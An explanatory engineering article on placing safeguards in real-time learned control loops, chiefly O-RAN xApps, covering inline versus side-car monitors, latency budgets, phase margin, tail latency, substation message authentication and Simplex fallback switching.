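# Where to place a safeguard in a real-time learned control loop: latency budgets, inline checks and side-car monitors

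## The control loop and the places where a safeguard can stand

In a control loop, a controller repeatedly measures a system, chooses an action and applies it. Thermostats, aircraft autopilots, substation voltage regulators and the software that moves a phone from one cell to the next all run control loops. For most of the history of control engineering, a person wrote the rule for choosing actions and could work out in advance what it would do. Many newer systems use a learned controller, a trained model that chooses the actions. Learned controllers can perform much better than the old rules, but nobody can predict everything they will do on unfamiliar or falsified inputs, and a loop that repeats many times a second is too fast for a person to catch a bad command. A safeguard does this instead, using additional software or hardware to check the data, the model or the commands.

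An inline safeguard is a check whose result the loop waits for before passing on data or an action. A side-car safeguard is a monitor that reads a copy of the loop's data without making the loop wait. The inline check can stop a harmful command before it takes effect, but it adds some delay to every cycle and one more part that can break. The side-car places almost no burden on the loop, but it usually raises an alarm only after the command has gone out. Choosing between them is hard in the abstract, so it helps to examine one real loop.

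### Open cellular networks and their three speeds

The radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that phones connect to. It consists of base stations and the software that runs them. Equipment makers traditionally kept the control logic inside their own base stations. In 2018 five mobile operators formed the O-RAN Alliance to open up these systems, as Chih-Lin I, Xu and colleagues recount in *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026). The O-RAN architecture splits the base station into units with published interfaces between them. It also adds RAN Intelligent Controllers (RICs), platforms that host control applications, often from third parties.

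O-RAN sorts this control work by speed. The table follows the division that Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues (2026) give in *From Telemetry to Intelligence*.

| Time per loop | Where the application runs | Name | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 s | Non-real-time RIC | rApp | Long-term policy, orchestration, model training |
| About 10 ms to 1 s | Near-real-time RIC | xApp | Choosing handover targets, dividing radio capacity |
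| Under 10 ms | The base station itself | dApp (proposed) | Control that needs raw local radio data |

The bottom row is still a research proposal. Chih-Lin I and colleagues point out that a round trip between a base station and an outside controller can take longer than the time available for one scheduling decision. The base station therefore keeps its own scheduler, and the RIC steers it from a higher level.

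The near-real-time RIC is the interesting controller for safeguards because it runs too fast for human review but perhaps slowly enough to fit an automated check. It connects to the base stations over the E2 interface. The base stations send it key performance measurements (KPMs), such as throughput, number of active users and share of radio capacity in use, and it sends back commands. *Understanding O-RAN* (Polese, Bonati and colleagues, 2022) describes four services on this link, including Report, which streams measurements to an xApp; Control, which carries a command to the base station; and Policy, which installs a standing rule that the base station then applies on its own.

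The fourth service, Insert, already makes the base station wait. When the base station is about to hand a phone over, it suspends the procedure, sends a message to the xApp and starts a timer. The xApp can refuse, approve, or name a different target cell. If the timer runs out first, the base station either carries on alone or drops the handover, depending on its configuration. *Managing O-RAN Networks* (2024) therefore classes Insert as synchronous and Policy as asynchronous. The base station is waiting for the controller here, but waiting for a safeguard would work the same way, because someone would still have to set a time limit and decide what happens when no answer comes.

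### One turn of the loop

A handover moves a phone's connection from one cell to another. Traditionally, the network triggers a handover when a neighbouring cell's signal exceeds the current cell's by some margin. In *Programmable and Customized Intelligence for Traffic Steering in 5G Networks*, Lacava, Polese and colleagues (2022) replaced that rule with an xApp trained by reinforcement learning. They connected a real near-real-time RIC to a simulated network of up to 126 users and 8 base stations, and reported throughput and spectral efficiency about 50% better on average than with traditional rules. Their system shows each stage of the loop.

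In the measurement step, the xApp subscribes once, specifying the KPMs it needs, the radio measurements of the serving and neighbouring cells, and the reporting interval. The base stations then stream reports with up to 40 different KPMs in this set-up.

*Transport.* The reports cross the E2 interface to the RIC's endpoint, which decodes and routes them. Platform services store the data and join it into one time series per user. If a value is missing, they fill in an older one from tens to a few hundred milliseconds earlier. The model can therefore receive a mixture of fresh and stale values even when there is no fault or attacker.

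*Decide.* For each phone the model outputs either "hand over to cell *c*" or "stay". Its training reward was

reward = β (log *R*ₜ₊₁ − log *R*ₜ) − *K*₀ e^(−δ(t − t′)),

where *R* is the user's throughput, β a weight for that user, and t′ the time of that user's previous handover. The last term applies only when a handover takes place. It is large just after the previous handover and fades with time, which discourages the model from bouncing a phone between cells. Lacava and colleagues first pose the problem with a hard ceiling on this cost, and then fold the ceiling into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard trick for turning a constraint into a penalty. That is sensible for training. It also means that the reward discourages rapid repeat handovers without forbidding them, and an operator who needs a firm limit has to enforce it somewhere outside the model.

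In the apply step, the xApp sends a control request over E2. The RIC picks the target cell, and the base station carries out the handover. *xDevSM* (Feraudo, Maxenti and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 4.5 ms from control request to acknowledgement on one open-source base-station program and 7 ms on another, measured on a testbed with real radios. Those requests changed a service's share of radio capacity. The paper did not time handovers in the same way.

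In the *observe* step, the next reports show whether the traffic moved. Feraudo and colleagues also ran a simple handover xApp, sent three handover commands during a 50 Mbit/s download, and saw the traffic shift between the two radio units' controllers each time.

An acknowledgement does not complete the control cycle. *SoK* (2026), an overview of decision engines in network control loops, treats an acknowledgement and a later change in the KPMs as separate milestones, and says that only a check of the outcome verifies the service. Feraudo and colleagues found that one of their two base-station programs correctly parsed and acknowledged commands that reconfigure a user's data channel but did not act on them, because its scheduler did not yet enforce them. A safeguard that relied only on acknowledgements would have missed this failure.

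### Five attachment points

A safeguard can attach to the loop at the incoming data, the controller program, the proposed action, the actuator or the observed outcome. This position determines what information the safeguard can check and how much of the damage is already done when it detects a problem.

A check on the incoming data can reject malformed messages, impossible values, or measurements that do not fit the recent past. This is the only point where a safeguard can keep a falsified KPM from reaching the model. It is also the point furthest from the harm, so a check here may reject strange data that would have led to a harmless decision, or accept normal-looking data that leads to a terrible one.

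A check on the controller program tests whether the running software is still the software the operator installed. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework* (Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues, 2025) does this by having each xApp hash its own memory with a fresh random seed and comparing the result with a trusted copy. This detects tampering, but not whether an untampered model is about to make a mistake.

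The natural place to enforce limits, such as the firm handover limit that the reward function lacks, is at the proposed action. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (2026) describes a check in the near-real-time RIC that compares each action with a local list of permitted bounds before execution and escalates any action outside them to the slower non-real-time RIC. The RIC can also resolve open conflicts between applications at this point. Polese and colleagues explain that if two xApps set the same parameter to different values, the RIC can detect the conflict and choose one value before it sends either command.

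The actuator, here the base station, comes later in the loop. It can reject a command and return a failure message, and it can apply its own limits. A safeguard here covers every command, whichever xApp sent it and whatever checks that xApp skipped. However, a base station has little information about the load on cells it does not run. A fallback controller (a simple, trusted controller that takes over when the learned one is stopped) would normally take effect at the actuator too. For handovers, the old signal-strength rule is an obvious candidate.

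Some problems appear only in the observed outcome. Two xApps may each make a reasonable change to a different parameter, yet together degrade service for the same users. Inspecting either command would not reveal the conflict, so Polese and colleagues assign such conflicts to checks after the action. In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) describe current conflict handling in O-RAN as mostly rule-based, either suppressing selected actions or rolling back the configuration once performance has dropped. However fast it is, a check at this point cannot prevent the action that caused the outcome, but it can undo that action or hold back the next one.

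### Waiting and packaging are separate questions

Placing a safeguard involves two choices that are often confused. The first is whether the control loop waits for the safeguard's result. The second is how to package the safeguard: as a plugin inside the controller's program, a separate process, a container next to the controller, or a separate device. Either option for the first choice can be combined with any option for the second.

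The word "sidecar" is the main source of confusion, because a sidecar can be inline. In cloud software, a sidecar is a helper container that runs next to an application's own container. Its best-known use is the service mesh, a layer of software that manages traffic between the parts of a large application by giving each part a small proxy. The proxy is packaged as a sidecar, but the application's requests normally pass through it and wait for it, so it is inline. Similarly, in Open RAN, Alimohammadi and colleagues describe their E2 message inspector as "a sidecar or plugin", although it scans every incoming message before the RIC dispatches it.

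| | The loop waits (inline safeguard) | The loop runs on (side-car safeguard) |
|---|---|---|
| Code inside the controller's program | A limit check just before the xApp sends its command | A background thread that analyses commands after they leave |
| Separate process or container | A service-mesh proxy; the E2 message inspector | A second xApp that reads the same KPMs and raises alarms |
| Separate device | A network sensor that all traffic must cross | A network sensor on a copy of the traffic |

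Confusing an inline check with a sidecar monitor leads to serious errors in a design review. An engineer who reads "sidecar" and assumes zero delay will leave the check out of the timing calculation. It is worse to assume that a check can block commands when it only receives a copy of them, because the design may then have no way to stop an unsafe one. Suspending the safeguard's process on a test system and watching the commands is a crude test that settles most cases. If the commands stop, or arrive late because each one first runs into a timeout, the safeguard is inline, regardless of its label in the architecture diagram.

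Packaging still matters for other reasons. A separate process can survive a crash of the controller, an operator can update it separately from the controller, and a compromised xApp cannot simply overwrite its memory. However, a separate process requires an extra message between processes, and an inline safeguard needs that message in every cycle.

Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks running programs against formal specifications, also distinguishes inline from outline monitors, but mostly by where the checking code runs rather than by whether the program waits for it. An inline monitor is checking code woven into the program, while an outline monitor runs outside it, as a separate process or on a separate machine. The field uses "synchronous" and "asynchronous" to describe whether the program waits. The two distinctions overlap in practice, because woven-in code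 usually runs before the program's next step. But an outline monitor can also be synchronous, with the program pausing after each event until the monitor returns a result. In a control loop, such a monitor counts as an inline safeguard because the loop has to wait for it.

### Taps and intrusion prevention

The distinction between inline and off-path placement is older than learned controllers and comes from network security. A network tap is a device spliced into a cable that passes all traffic straight through and sends a copy to a third port, where a sensor can analyze it without a tight deadline. InformIT's *Introduction to Network-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* calls such sensors passive and says they are more common than inline sensors because they add no handling step and so don't delay packets. It says the main reason to put a sensor inline is to block attacks when it detects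 them.

*Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) is the standard reference, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It defines intrusion detection as monitoring events and analysing them for signs of incidents, and intrusion prevention as doing that and also trying to stop the incidents. Strictly, "prevention" therefore refers to what a system does, regardless of where it sits, and the guide illustrates inline and passive sensor layouts separately. But a sensor's position limits which of the listed responses it can carry out. A sensor on a tap can have a firewall reconfigured, which helps against the next packet, but only a device holding the packet that carries the attack can change that packet's content.

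A safeguard's position can even be a configuration setting. Cisco's *Introducing the Sensor* explains that an operator can run the same sensor's interfaces in promiscuous mode, where it monitors passively, or join them in "inline pairs" that all traffic must pass through.

The analogy is limited because withholding a command in a control loop can itself cause harm. If an inline sensor drops a legitimate packet, the sender can usually retransmit it with little loss. But the phone keeps moving away from its cell while a safeguard withholds a handover command, so a false alarm can cause the failure that the safeguard is there to prevent.

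### Three quantities that placement changes

Detection speed depends as much on where a safeguard attaches to the loop as on whether it runs inline or as a side-car. A check on incoming messages can flag a bad one before the xApp reads it. A check on outcomes has to wait for evidence. Alimohammadi and colleagues put the typical KPM reporting interval at one second, so up to a second can pass before the first sign of trouble reaches the RIC. An inline safeguard can use only what it can compute in the time available, which limits the quality of its detection. A side-car can compare many cycles and catch slow drifts that look normal in any single message.

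Placement also changes how much a safeguard disrupts functions that already work. An inline safeguard lengthens every cycle, including the vast majority in which nothing is wrong, and its false alarms stop good commands. A side-car's false alarms mostly take up people's attention, unless they trigger an automatic response. But side-cars still use processors and memory, which can slow the controller on a crowded server.

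The power to block is the most unevenly divided of the three. A side-car can revoke an xApp's rights, trigger a rollback or call an operator, but these steps affect only what happens next. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation* states that its own after-the-fact monitoring "cannot prevent unsafe actions". Undoing a command also usually adds overhead, since correcting a bad handover takes another handover. On the testbed of Feraudo and colleagues, acknowledgements came back in 4.5 to 7 ms. At that speed, a side-car alarm will often arrive after the base station has accepted the command, and can then only shorten the time that a bad setting stays in force.

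## Measuring how much time the loop can spare

Before choosing an inline safeguard, an engineer has to find out how long the loop can afford to wait. Belter and Głąbowski start from a simple condition:

decision time + assurance time + enforcement time ≤ control time.

Assurance time is how long the safeguard takes. Enforcement time is how long the action needs to take effect, and control time is the longest the whole sequence may last. Moving two terms across gives the limit on the safeguard:

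assurance time ≤ control time − decision time − enforcement time.

The right-hand side is the latency budget. Belter and Głąbowski say that communication and other processing also use part of the cycle, although their formula has no separate term for them. In a cellular loop, it is safer to give measurement and transport separate terms, because they can easily take longer than the model.

### Why the loop's period is not the budget

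Belter and Głąbowski warn against treating the near-real-time RIC's range of 10 ms to 1 s as the time available for a safeguard, since the other stages need most of it. The deadline can also be much shorter than the period. For example, the scheduler in OCUDU, an open-source 5G base-station project hosted by the Linux Foundation, works in slots of 500 microseconds (µs). In *The OCUDU dApp Platform*, O'Shea, Pennybacker and Kharchenko (2026) give an outside scheduling module only 100 µs of that to cover preparing the inputs, running the module, validating its answer and committing the result. A budget based on the slot length would be five times too large, even before subtracting the time for any of these steps.

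The table below works through an invented xApp loop with a 100 ms deadline. The clock starts when the base station finishes a measurement and stops when the new setting takes effect.

| Stage | Typical cycle | Slow cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Report travels to the RIC | 5 ms | 10 ms |
| RIC decodes, stores and joins the data | 8 ms | 20 ms |
| Input waits for the xApp | 2 ms | 10 ms |
| Model chooses an action | 1 ms | 5 ms |
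| Command travels back and takes effect | 7 ms | 15 ms |
| Reserve for growth and measurement error | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| **Left for all inline safeguards** | **67 ms** | **30 ms** |

Some of these numbers are based on published work. Hwang and Krishnamachari's *Profiling and Scheduling Complex O-RAN Applications Across the 5G Edge and Cloud* (2026) puts transport delay below 1 ms for computers at the base station, at 1 to 10 ms for a nearby site, and above 10 ms for the cloud. The 7 ms for the returning command matches the slower of the two average acknowledgement times that Feraudo and colleagues measured. The separate line for waiting follows *ScalO-RAN* (2023), which defines an xApp's inference time as queuing time plus execution time and measures how both change when applications share a server. The rest are guesses, which an operator would replace with figures from traces of its own network.

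The design budget is 30 ms, shared by all inline safeguards in the loop. An input check and an action check that each need 20 ms in a slow cycle would both pass separate reviews, but together they would need 40 ms and exceed the budget.

Adding up slow-cycle times also gives a weaker guarantee than it seems to. Suppose each of the five stages exceeds its listed time in only one cycle in a thousand. If the slow cycles all fall at different times, some stage runs over in five cycles in a thousand, so the 60 ms total is only guaranteed to hold in 99.5% of cycles. In practice, the total may be far too pessimistic, or about right if one overloaded server slows all the stages at once. Measuring the whole path avoids this guesswork and requires only one clock, because the base station can timestamp each report as it leaves and record when the resulting command takes effect.

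### What delay does to stability

A delay can do harm even when the loop meets its deadline. A feedback loop works by correcting errors, and a correction that comes late enough makes the error worse.

Control engineers describe the risk with two numbers, the crossover frequency and the phase margin. In a typical loop, a slow wave comes back larger after one trip around the loop, and a fast wave comes back smaller. The crossover frequency is the frequency at which the wave comes back the same size. The phase margin is the extra lag at that frequency, in degrees of the wave's cycle, that would make the correction reinforce the error, so that the loop oscillates without settling. Designers often aim for a margin of around 45 degrees.

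A delay does not change the size of a wave, only its timing. In a delay of *τ* seconds, a wave of frequency *f* gets through *f* × *τ* cycles, and each cycle has 360 degrees. This gives

phase lost (degrees) = 360 × crossover frequency (Hz) × added delay (s).

A loop with a crossover of 1 Hz and a phase margin of 45 degrees loses 360 × 1 × 0.08 = 28.8 degrees when a safeguard adds 80 ms of delay, which leaves 16.2 degrees. The loop remains stable but settles badly. In a textbook second-order loop, this drop in margin raises the overshoot after a sudden change from a little over 20% to a little over 60%. An added delay of 125 ms reduces the margin to zero. A faster loop tolerates less delay. With a 2 Hz crossover and the same initial margin, 80 ms removes 57.6 degrees and makes the loop unstable.

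A loop's deadline and its stability each limit how long it can wait, and the smaller limit applies. Using the full 30 ms from the table would reduce the phase margin by 10.8 degrees at a 1 Hz crossover, which many loops could accept, and by 43.2 degrees at 4 Hz.

A safeguard can delay each command without reducing the command rate. Suppose the loop takes a measurement every 100 ms and finishes its work in 20 ms. The safeguard can run in the remaining 80 ms, and the loop still issues ten commands a second. However, each command now uses data that is 80 ms older, so the loop loses the full 28.8 degrees. A phone in a car moving at 30 m/s travels another 2.4 m in that time.

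The phase margin shrinks further if the loop has no idle time, because the safeguard then stretches the cycle from 100 ms to 180 ms and the loop holds each command for longer. Holding a command constant for one period acts roughly like a delay of half a period, so the longer hold adds another 40 ms to the safeguard's own 80 ms. The total of 120 ms reduces the phase margin by 43.2 degrees, to 1.8 degrees. Starting the next measurement while the safeguard is still checking the previous action would restore the 100 ms cycle and remove the extra 40 ms, but the data behind each command would be just as old.

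These formulas suit loops that make small, continuous adjustments, such as those in voltage regulators. A handover xApp chooses between "stay" and "move", and has no crossover frequency to look up. An engineer can still measure how much delay it tolerates by adding artificial delay to the loop in small steps on a test network and recording when repeat handovers or dropped connections start to rise. The engineer can run this experiment before building a safeguard.

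### Averages hide the slow cycles

A 100 ms loop runs 864,000 times a day, so a safeguard that meets its deadline in 99.9% of cycles will miss it 864 times a day. Engineers can learn almost nothing about those misses from the safeguard's average running time. They need its tail latency, which is the delay in the slowest small fraction of cases. P99.9 is the time within which 999 out of 1,000 cases finish, and P50 is the median.

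In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) timed a safeguard on a wheeled robot with a 50 ms control period. The safeguard, a type called Simplex, checks in every cycle whether a trusted controller could still recover the robot after the proposed command. Over 81,749 cycles, the check took 0.0281 ms on average and 4.13 ms in the worst case.

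This safeguard fits comfortably, since even its worst cycle used less than a tenth of the period. But the worst cycle took about 147 times as long as the average one. An engineer who reserved ten times the average, or 0.28 ms, would have had only about a fifteenth of the time the worst cycle needed.

The 4.13 ms is also only the worst case the team observed. At 20 cycles a second, 81,749 cycles come to about 68 minutes of driving. Under a common statistical rule, if an event does not occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Here that limit is about one in 27,000 cycles, or one every 23 minutes. The test therefore can't rule out a 10 ms cycle every half hour, and slow cycles tend to cluster, which weakens the evidence further. Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis to explain the gap between the average and the worst case.

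### One request on a quiet machine and a busy one

The slowest cases often depend more on the computer than on the check. The clearest measurements of this are in *Real-Time dApps for AI-RAN* (O'Shea, Pennybacker and Kharchenko, 2026), the companion study to the OCUDU platform paper. The study examines whether a scheduler with a 100 µs deadline can wait for an answer from a separate process.

The team took one request of about 3.2 KB, describing 16 candidates for radio capacity, and sent it to the same decision function by six routes. The simplest was a direct call inside the base station's own program. Others went through shared memory or through network-style sockets on the same machine. Each route carried 20,000 requests on a quiet machine, and 20,000 more while the machine was also running a live cell. Four of the routes show the pattern, with all times in microseconds:

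| Route | Quiet, P50 | Quiet, P99.9 | Cell on air, P99.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 0.27 | 0.29 | 5.2 |
| Shared memory between processes | 0.78 | 0.94 | 16.8 |
| SCTP socket | 13 | 16 | 181 |
| ZeroMQ messages between processes | 18 | 21 | 787 |

SCTP is the transport protocol that the E2 interface uses, and ZeroMQ is a popular messaging library. On the quiet machine, all the routes finish well within the deadline. With the cell on air, the two message routes miss it in 0.35% (SCTP) and 0.69% (ZeroMQ) of requests. If the scheduler sent one request per slot, or 2,000 a second, the SCTP route would return seven late answers every second.

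The median for the SCTP route was 13 µs both on the quiet machine and with the cell on air, while P99.9 grew more than elevenfold. A team that benchmarked its safeguard on an idle server, or looked only at medians on a busy one, would have approved a design that fails several times a second.

O'Shea and colleagues trace the long delays to waking the receiving process. With the socket routes, that process sleeps until a message arrives, then waits for the operating system to give it a processor, which sometimes takes a while on a busy machine. The shared-memory route avoids this delay because its receiver never sleeps, but it keeps one processor core busy just checking for requests. Even this route missed the deadline in 0.04% of cases, although its P99.9 was only 16.8 µs. At 2,000 requests a second, that is still almost one miss per second, so P99.9 is not strict enough for a loop this fast.

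The 787 µs reply arrives after the 500 µs slot has ended, too late for the decision it was meant for. The base station can fall back on its ordinary decision, but it has already lost the time it spent waiting.

The direct-call figure of 0.29 µs at P99.9 on the quiet machine is encouraging for inline safeguards because it covers a check as well as the call. Before using the answer, the base station confirms that the module has named valid candidates, stayed within the available radio capacity and used only the powers that the operator has granted. However, the module is not isolated, because it runs inside the base station's program with all of that program's privileges.

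The exact numbers warrant caution because the authors work for DeepSig, the company presenting the platform that relies on the direct call, and they tested on one computer with a small cell and three phones. They expect the socket routes to get worse under more load, which is plausible, but they have not measured it. The pattern of stable medians and sharply growing tails, however, is familiar from busy servers.

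Safeguards in slower loops can still run in separate processes. In the invented 100 ms loop, even the 787 µs ZeroMQ delay would use less than 3% of the 30 ms budget. An xApp safeguard usually has time to run in its own process, but a safeguard inside the base station's scheduler often doesn't.

Moving the data can also take longer than checking it. *Bringing dApps to OCUDU* (2026) measured about 69 µs for converting a block of raw radio data and writing it to shared memory, mostly because of the volume of data. If a safeguard needed this data and had a 100 µs deadline, it would have about 31 µs left to check it.

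### Running a model inside an xApp

Many safeguards are themselves small learned models, such as a classifier that flags suspicious measurements. *Enabling Real-Time AI in O-RAN* (Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports how long two small classifiers of network state took to run when compiled directly into an xApp on a working testbed. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability, took 1 to 5 µs, and a small neural network took 10 to 25 µs. The complete service took up to 4 ms from end to end. In cycles near that maximum, even the neural network would account for less than 1% of the time, so making it twice as fast would barely change the total.

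The training data was synthetic, so the accuracy figures may not hold for a real network. The timing figures are less affected, because a model of fixed size does nearly the same arithmetic whatever the input values.

The tail latency is less reassuring. Obiuwevwi and colleagues project that both models would meet a 10 ms limit in more than 95% of loop executions. That is fine for a side-car, but an inline safeguard with a 95% success rate would return five late verdicts every second in a loop that runs 100 times a second. The true rate may be much better than 95%, but an operator would have to know it before letting the loop wait for the safeguard.

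### A check that did not fit

In a well-known case from electrical substations, a sound security check took too long. When a protective relay detects a short circuit, it sends a circuit breaker a message to open. Under IEC 61850, the international standard for substation communication, these trip messages usually travel as GOOSE (Generic Object Oriented Substation Event) messages, broadcast directly over the local network. The strictest performance class allows about 3 ms for the whole transfer, including processing at both ends.

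GOOSE on its own does not prove who sent a message, so an attacker on the network could forge a trip command. The first version of the companion security standard, IEC 62351-6 (2007), used RSA signatures to address this. The sender signs each message with a private key, and every receiver verifies the signature with the matching public key. This is strong protection because a receiver can check a signature but can't produce one.

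RSA signing requires long calculations with very large numbers. On the modest processors in many relays, producing one signature could take the entire 3 ms or more. A relay also sends a burst of repeats after each event in case the network loses a message, and each repeat has a new sequence number, so it needs a new signature. Relays could not easily sign messages in advance because each message contains the time of the fault.

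The 2020 edition of the standard switched to message authentication codes. The sender uses a secret key it shares with the receivers to compute a short tag, which the receivers recompute and compare. This takes a small fraction of the time of an RSA signature. Devices still do the slow public-key work, but they do it when they obtain the shared key from a server, well before any short circuit.

The replacement is weaker in one respect, because every device in the group holds the same key and a compromised receiver can forge messages from any other member. The substation also depends on a key server. For trip messages this looks like the right tradeoff, since even a well-authenticated command can leave equipment burning if it reaches the breaker late.

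### Making room for a safeguard

If a check takes longer than the loop can spare, an engineer can sometimes do most of the computation in advance. Jäger and colleagues made their robot safeguard fast this way. Computing the positions from which a trusted controller can recover took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each controller setting. The robot stores the results, so in each cycle it only has to check whether its predicted position lies inside a stored region.

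Stored results are only as reliable as the model used to compute them. In idealised simulation, predicting one control period ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 m of its path. On the real robot, with the same prediction and injected faults, the largest deviations ranged from 5.4 to 11.4 m, depending on the setting and the curve. Only a prediction 15 periods ahead kept every tested setting within the limit, and nobody would have discovered the need for it from the timing figures.

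Another option is to use a faster test. Checking whether a proposed setting lies between two limits takes almost no time, but checking for conflicts among all active controllers takes rapidly longer as their number grows. Belter and Głąbowski note that *N* control loops form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 loops and 780 for 40. They propose keeping a map of which loops depend on which resources, so that the safeguard examines only the loops that the current action could affect. They have not yet measured how much time this saves.

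A simpler model may also be accurate enough. Obiuwevwi and colleagues compared six models on their classification task and found accuracies between 0.88 and 0.90, so choosing the one that needed the least compute would have sacrificed very little accuracy. They attribute the similarity to the structure of their synthetic problem, and accuracies could differ more on a harder task. Trying the simpler model first is still worthwhile, since the comparison takes little effort and may show that nothing larger is needed.

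The last option is to harden the controller's own model, which may add no step to the loop. An early O-RAN example is *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (Chiejina, Kim and colleagues, 2024). The team built two versions of an xApp that detects radio jamming, one that reads images of the radio spectrum and one that reads KPMs. They also wrote a malicious xApp that slightly altered the data in the RIC's shared database, which cut accuracy from 98% to 0% for the image version and from 97.9% to 3.7% for the KPM version.

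They used defensive distillation, which trains a teacher model and then a student model. The teacher learns to give softer answers, such as "80% jamming, 20% clear" instead of near certainty. The student learns from these answers, which should make it less sensitive to small changes in its input. Only the student runs in the xApp, where it replaces the original model. Under attack, it reached 96% accuracy with images and 98.3% with KPMs.

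The 2024 results look excellent, but they show only that the student withstood the attacks Chiejina and colleagues ran, not that it would withstand an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it. Distillation already had a poor record by then. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published stronger attacks that fooled distilled image classifiers every time. A hardened model also gives no verdict that could stop a command, so when it makes a mistake, the bad action goes straight to the base station unless a separate safeguard catches it.

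## Measuring how long a fault can run before it does harm

The latency budget limits how long an inline safeguard can take. A side-car must instead stop the effects of a bad command before they cause damage. It has to do this within the reaction window, which runs from the bad action or input until it is too late to prevent the harm.

A side-car is fast enough only if

wait for a sample + transport + detection + switching + fallback's time to take effect < time to harm.

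Suppose a learned controller sends too much traffic to one cell. The cell's queue has 8 MB of space left, and data arrives 100 MB/s faster than it leaves, so the queue overflows after 80 ms. The table shows a side-car that would be fast enough to act before then.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Wait for the next queue reading (100 a second) | up to 10 ms |
| Reading travels to the monitor | 5 ms |
| Monitor collects two more readings to be sure | 20 ms |
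| Switch to the fallback controller | 5 ms |
| Fallback stops the excess traffic | 10 ms |
| **Total** | **50 ms** |

In 50 ms the queue grows by 5 MB, which leaves 3 MB to spare. If the monitor received only one report a second, as much as 100 MB of excess could arrive before the first sign of trouble, so even a perfect detector could act too late. Because the fallback takes 10 ms to take effect, the reaction window closes at 70 ms, although the queue doesn't overflow until 80 ms.

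The window depends on the state of the system when the fault begins. With 2 MB of room, the queue would have overflowed in 20 ms, so an engineer should start from the fullest queue that normal operation produces and the fastest growth that the learned controller can cause. Many faults also speed up. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) models cell load with two settings, in which an uncorrected deviation can grow by 48% or by 8% per step. A deviation that starts halfway to overload would reach it in less than two steps at the higher rate and in about nine at the lower.

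Measured reaction times can be much longer than the detector's running time suggests. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) describes an arbiter that settles conflicts between AI agents in a cellular network. To enforce a decision, the arbiter writes new quotas into the running base station and waits for a reload. The paper reports a median of 264.7 ms for this step over 750 measurements, more than three times the 80 ms in the queue example. The whole loop takes an estimated 7 s or so. The interval between an agent's turns accounts for 5 s of that, and instant enforcement would save only about a quarter of a second. The paper calls enforcement the bottleneck, which is true only in comparison with the arbiter's own computation.

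### The Simplex architecture

Stopping a learned controller helps only if something else can take over. The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s to try out new controllers on live equipment. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that contain large general-purpose models.

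A Simplex architecture combines a learned controller, a fallback controller and a monitor that switches between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for a laboratory pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to keep a pole balanced upright at its end.

1. A trusted program measures the angles of the arm and the pole and works out how fast they are changing.
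2. It sends these values to a neural network, which runs in a separate virtual machine and returns a motor command. The trusted program also computes the fallback's command.
3. Every 2 ms, the monitor combines the angles and speeds into an instability index. The index is 0 when the pole is upright and still, and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback can certainly recover.
4. While the index stays below 1, the motor receives the network's command. Once it reaches 1, the motor receives the fallback's command.
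5. The fallback keeps control until the index drops below 0.1. Without this gap, the system could flip rapidly between the two controllers.

The pendulum's monitor checks the state, not the proposed command. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a single wrong command could, in principle, move the pole from inside the region to a position it can't recover from before the next check. Preventing this requires predicting the state the command would lead to. They left this prediction out because computing time was limited and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

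The robot safeguard of Jäger and colleagues does make this prediction, and it checks each command before sending it. Simplex can therefore be inline, as on the robot, or a side-car, as on the pendulum. The pendulum's commands go out without waiting for individual checks, so safety depends on the monitor and the fallback together taking less time to act than the pendulum takes to fall.

### Safe, recoverable and trigger sets

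The hardest part of building a Simplex system is deciding when to switch to the fallback. Al-Eryani describes the choice with three nested sets of states. The safe set contains every acceptable state. The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can bring the system back to normal without leaving the safe set. The monitor triggers the switch when the system leaves the third set, called the trigger set.

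A state can be safe without being recoverable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car has not yet hit the wall, but it will in about 14 ms, however hard it brakes. Al-Eryani calls confusing safe states with recoverable ones a common error and describes a state like the car's as "already lost".

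How much the safe and recoverable sets differ depends on the strength of the fallback. In Al-Eryani's faster-growing model, a deviation at the overload limit can grow by 48% of that limit in one step. A fallback that can remove at least that much per step can hold any safe state, so the two sets are the same. A weaker fallback has to take over before the deviation reaches the limit. Al-Eryani also requires the fallback to have more control authority than the learned controller, since otherwise it might not be able to undo what the learned controller did.

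In the queue example, suppose the cap is 20 MB, so every level up to that is safe. The fallback needs 10 ms to take effect, during which the queue can grow by 1 MB, so only levels up to 19 MB are recoverable. The steps before the fallback take another 40 ms, during which the queue can grow by 4 MB, so the monitor has to trip at 15 MB.

This calculation follows a common rule, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), that shrinks the recoverable set by the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the length of a timestep. A slower reaction requires a larger margin, so if the whole reaction took 150 ms instead of 50 ms, the monitor would have to trip at 5 MB. A queue that often reaches 8 MB in ordinary bursts would never trip the faster monitor, but it would trip the slower one many times a day, and each time the network would lose the benefit of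 the learned controller. At 250 ms the trigger level would be below zero, so no setting would work.

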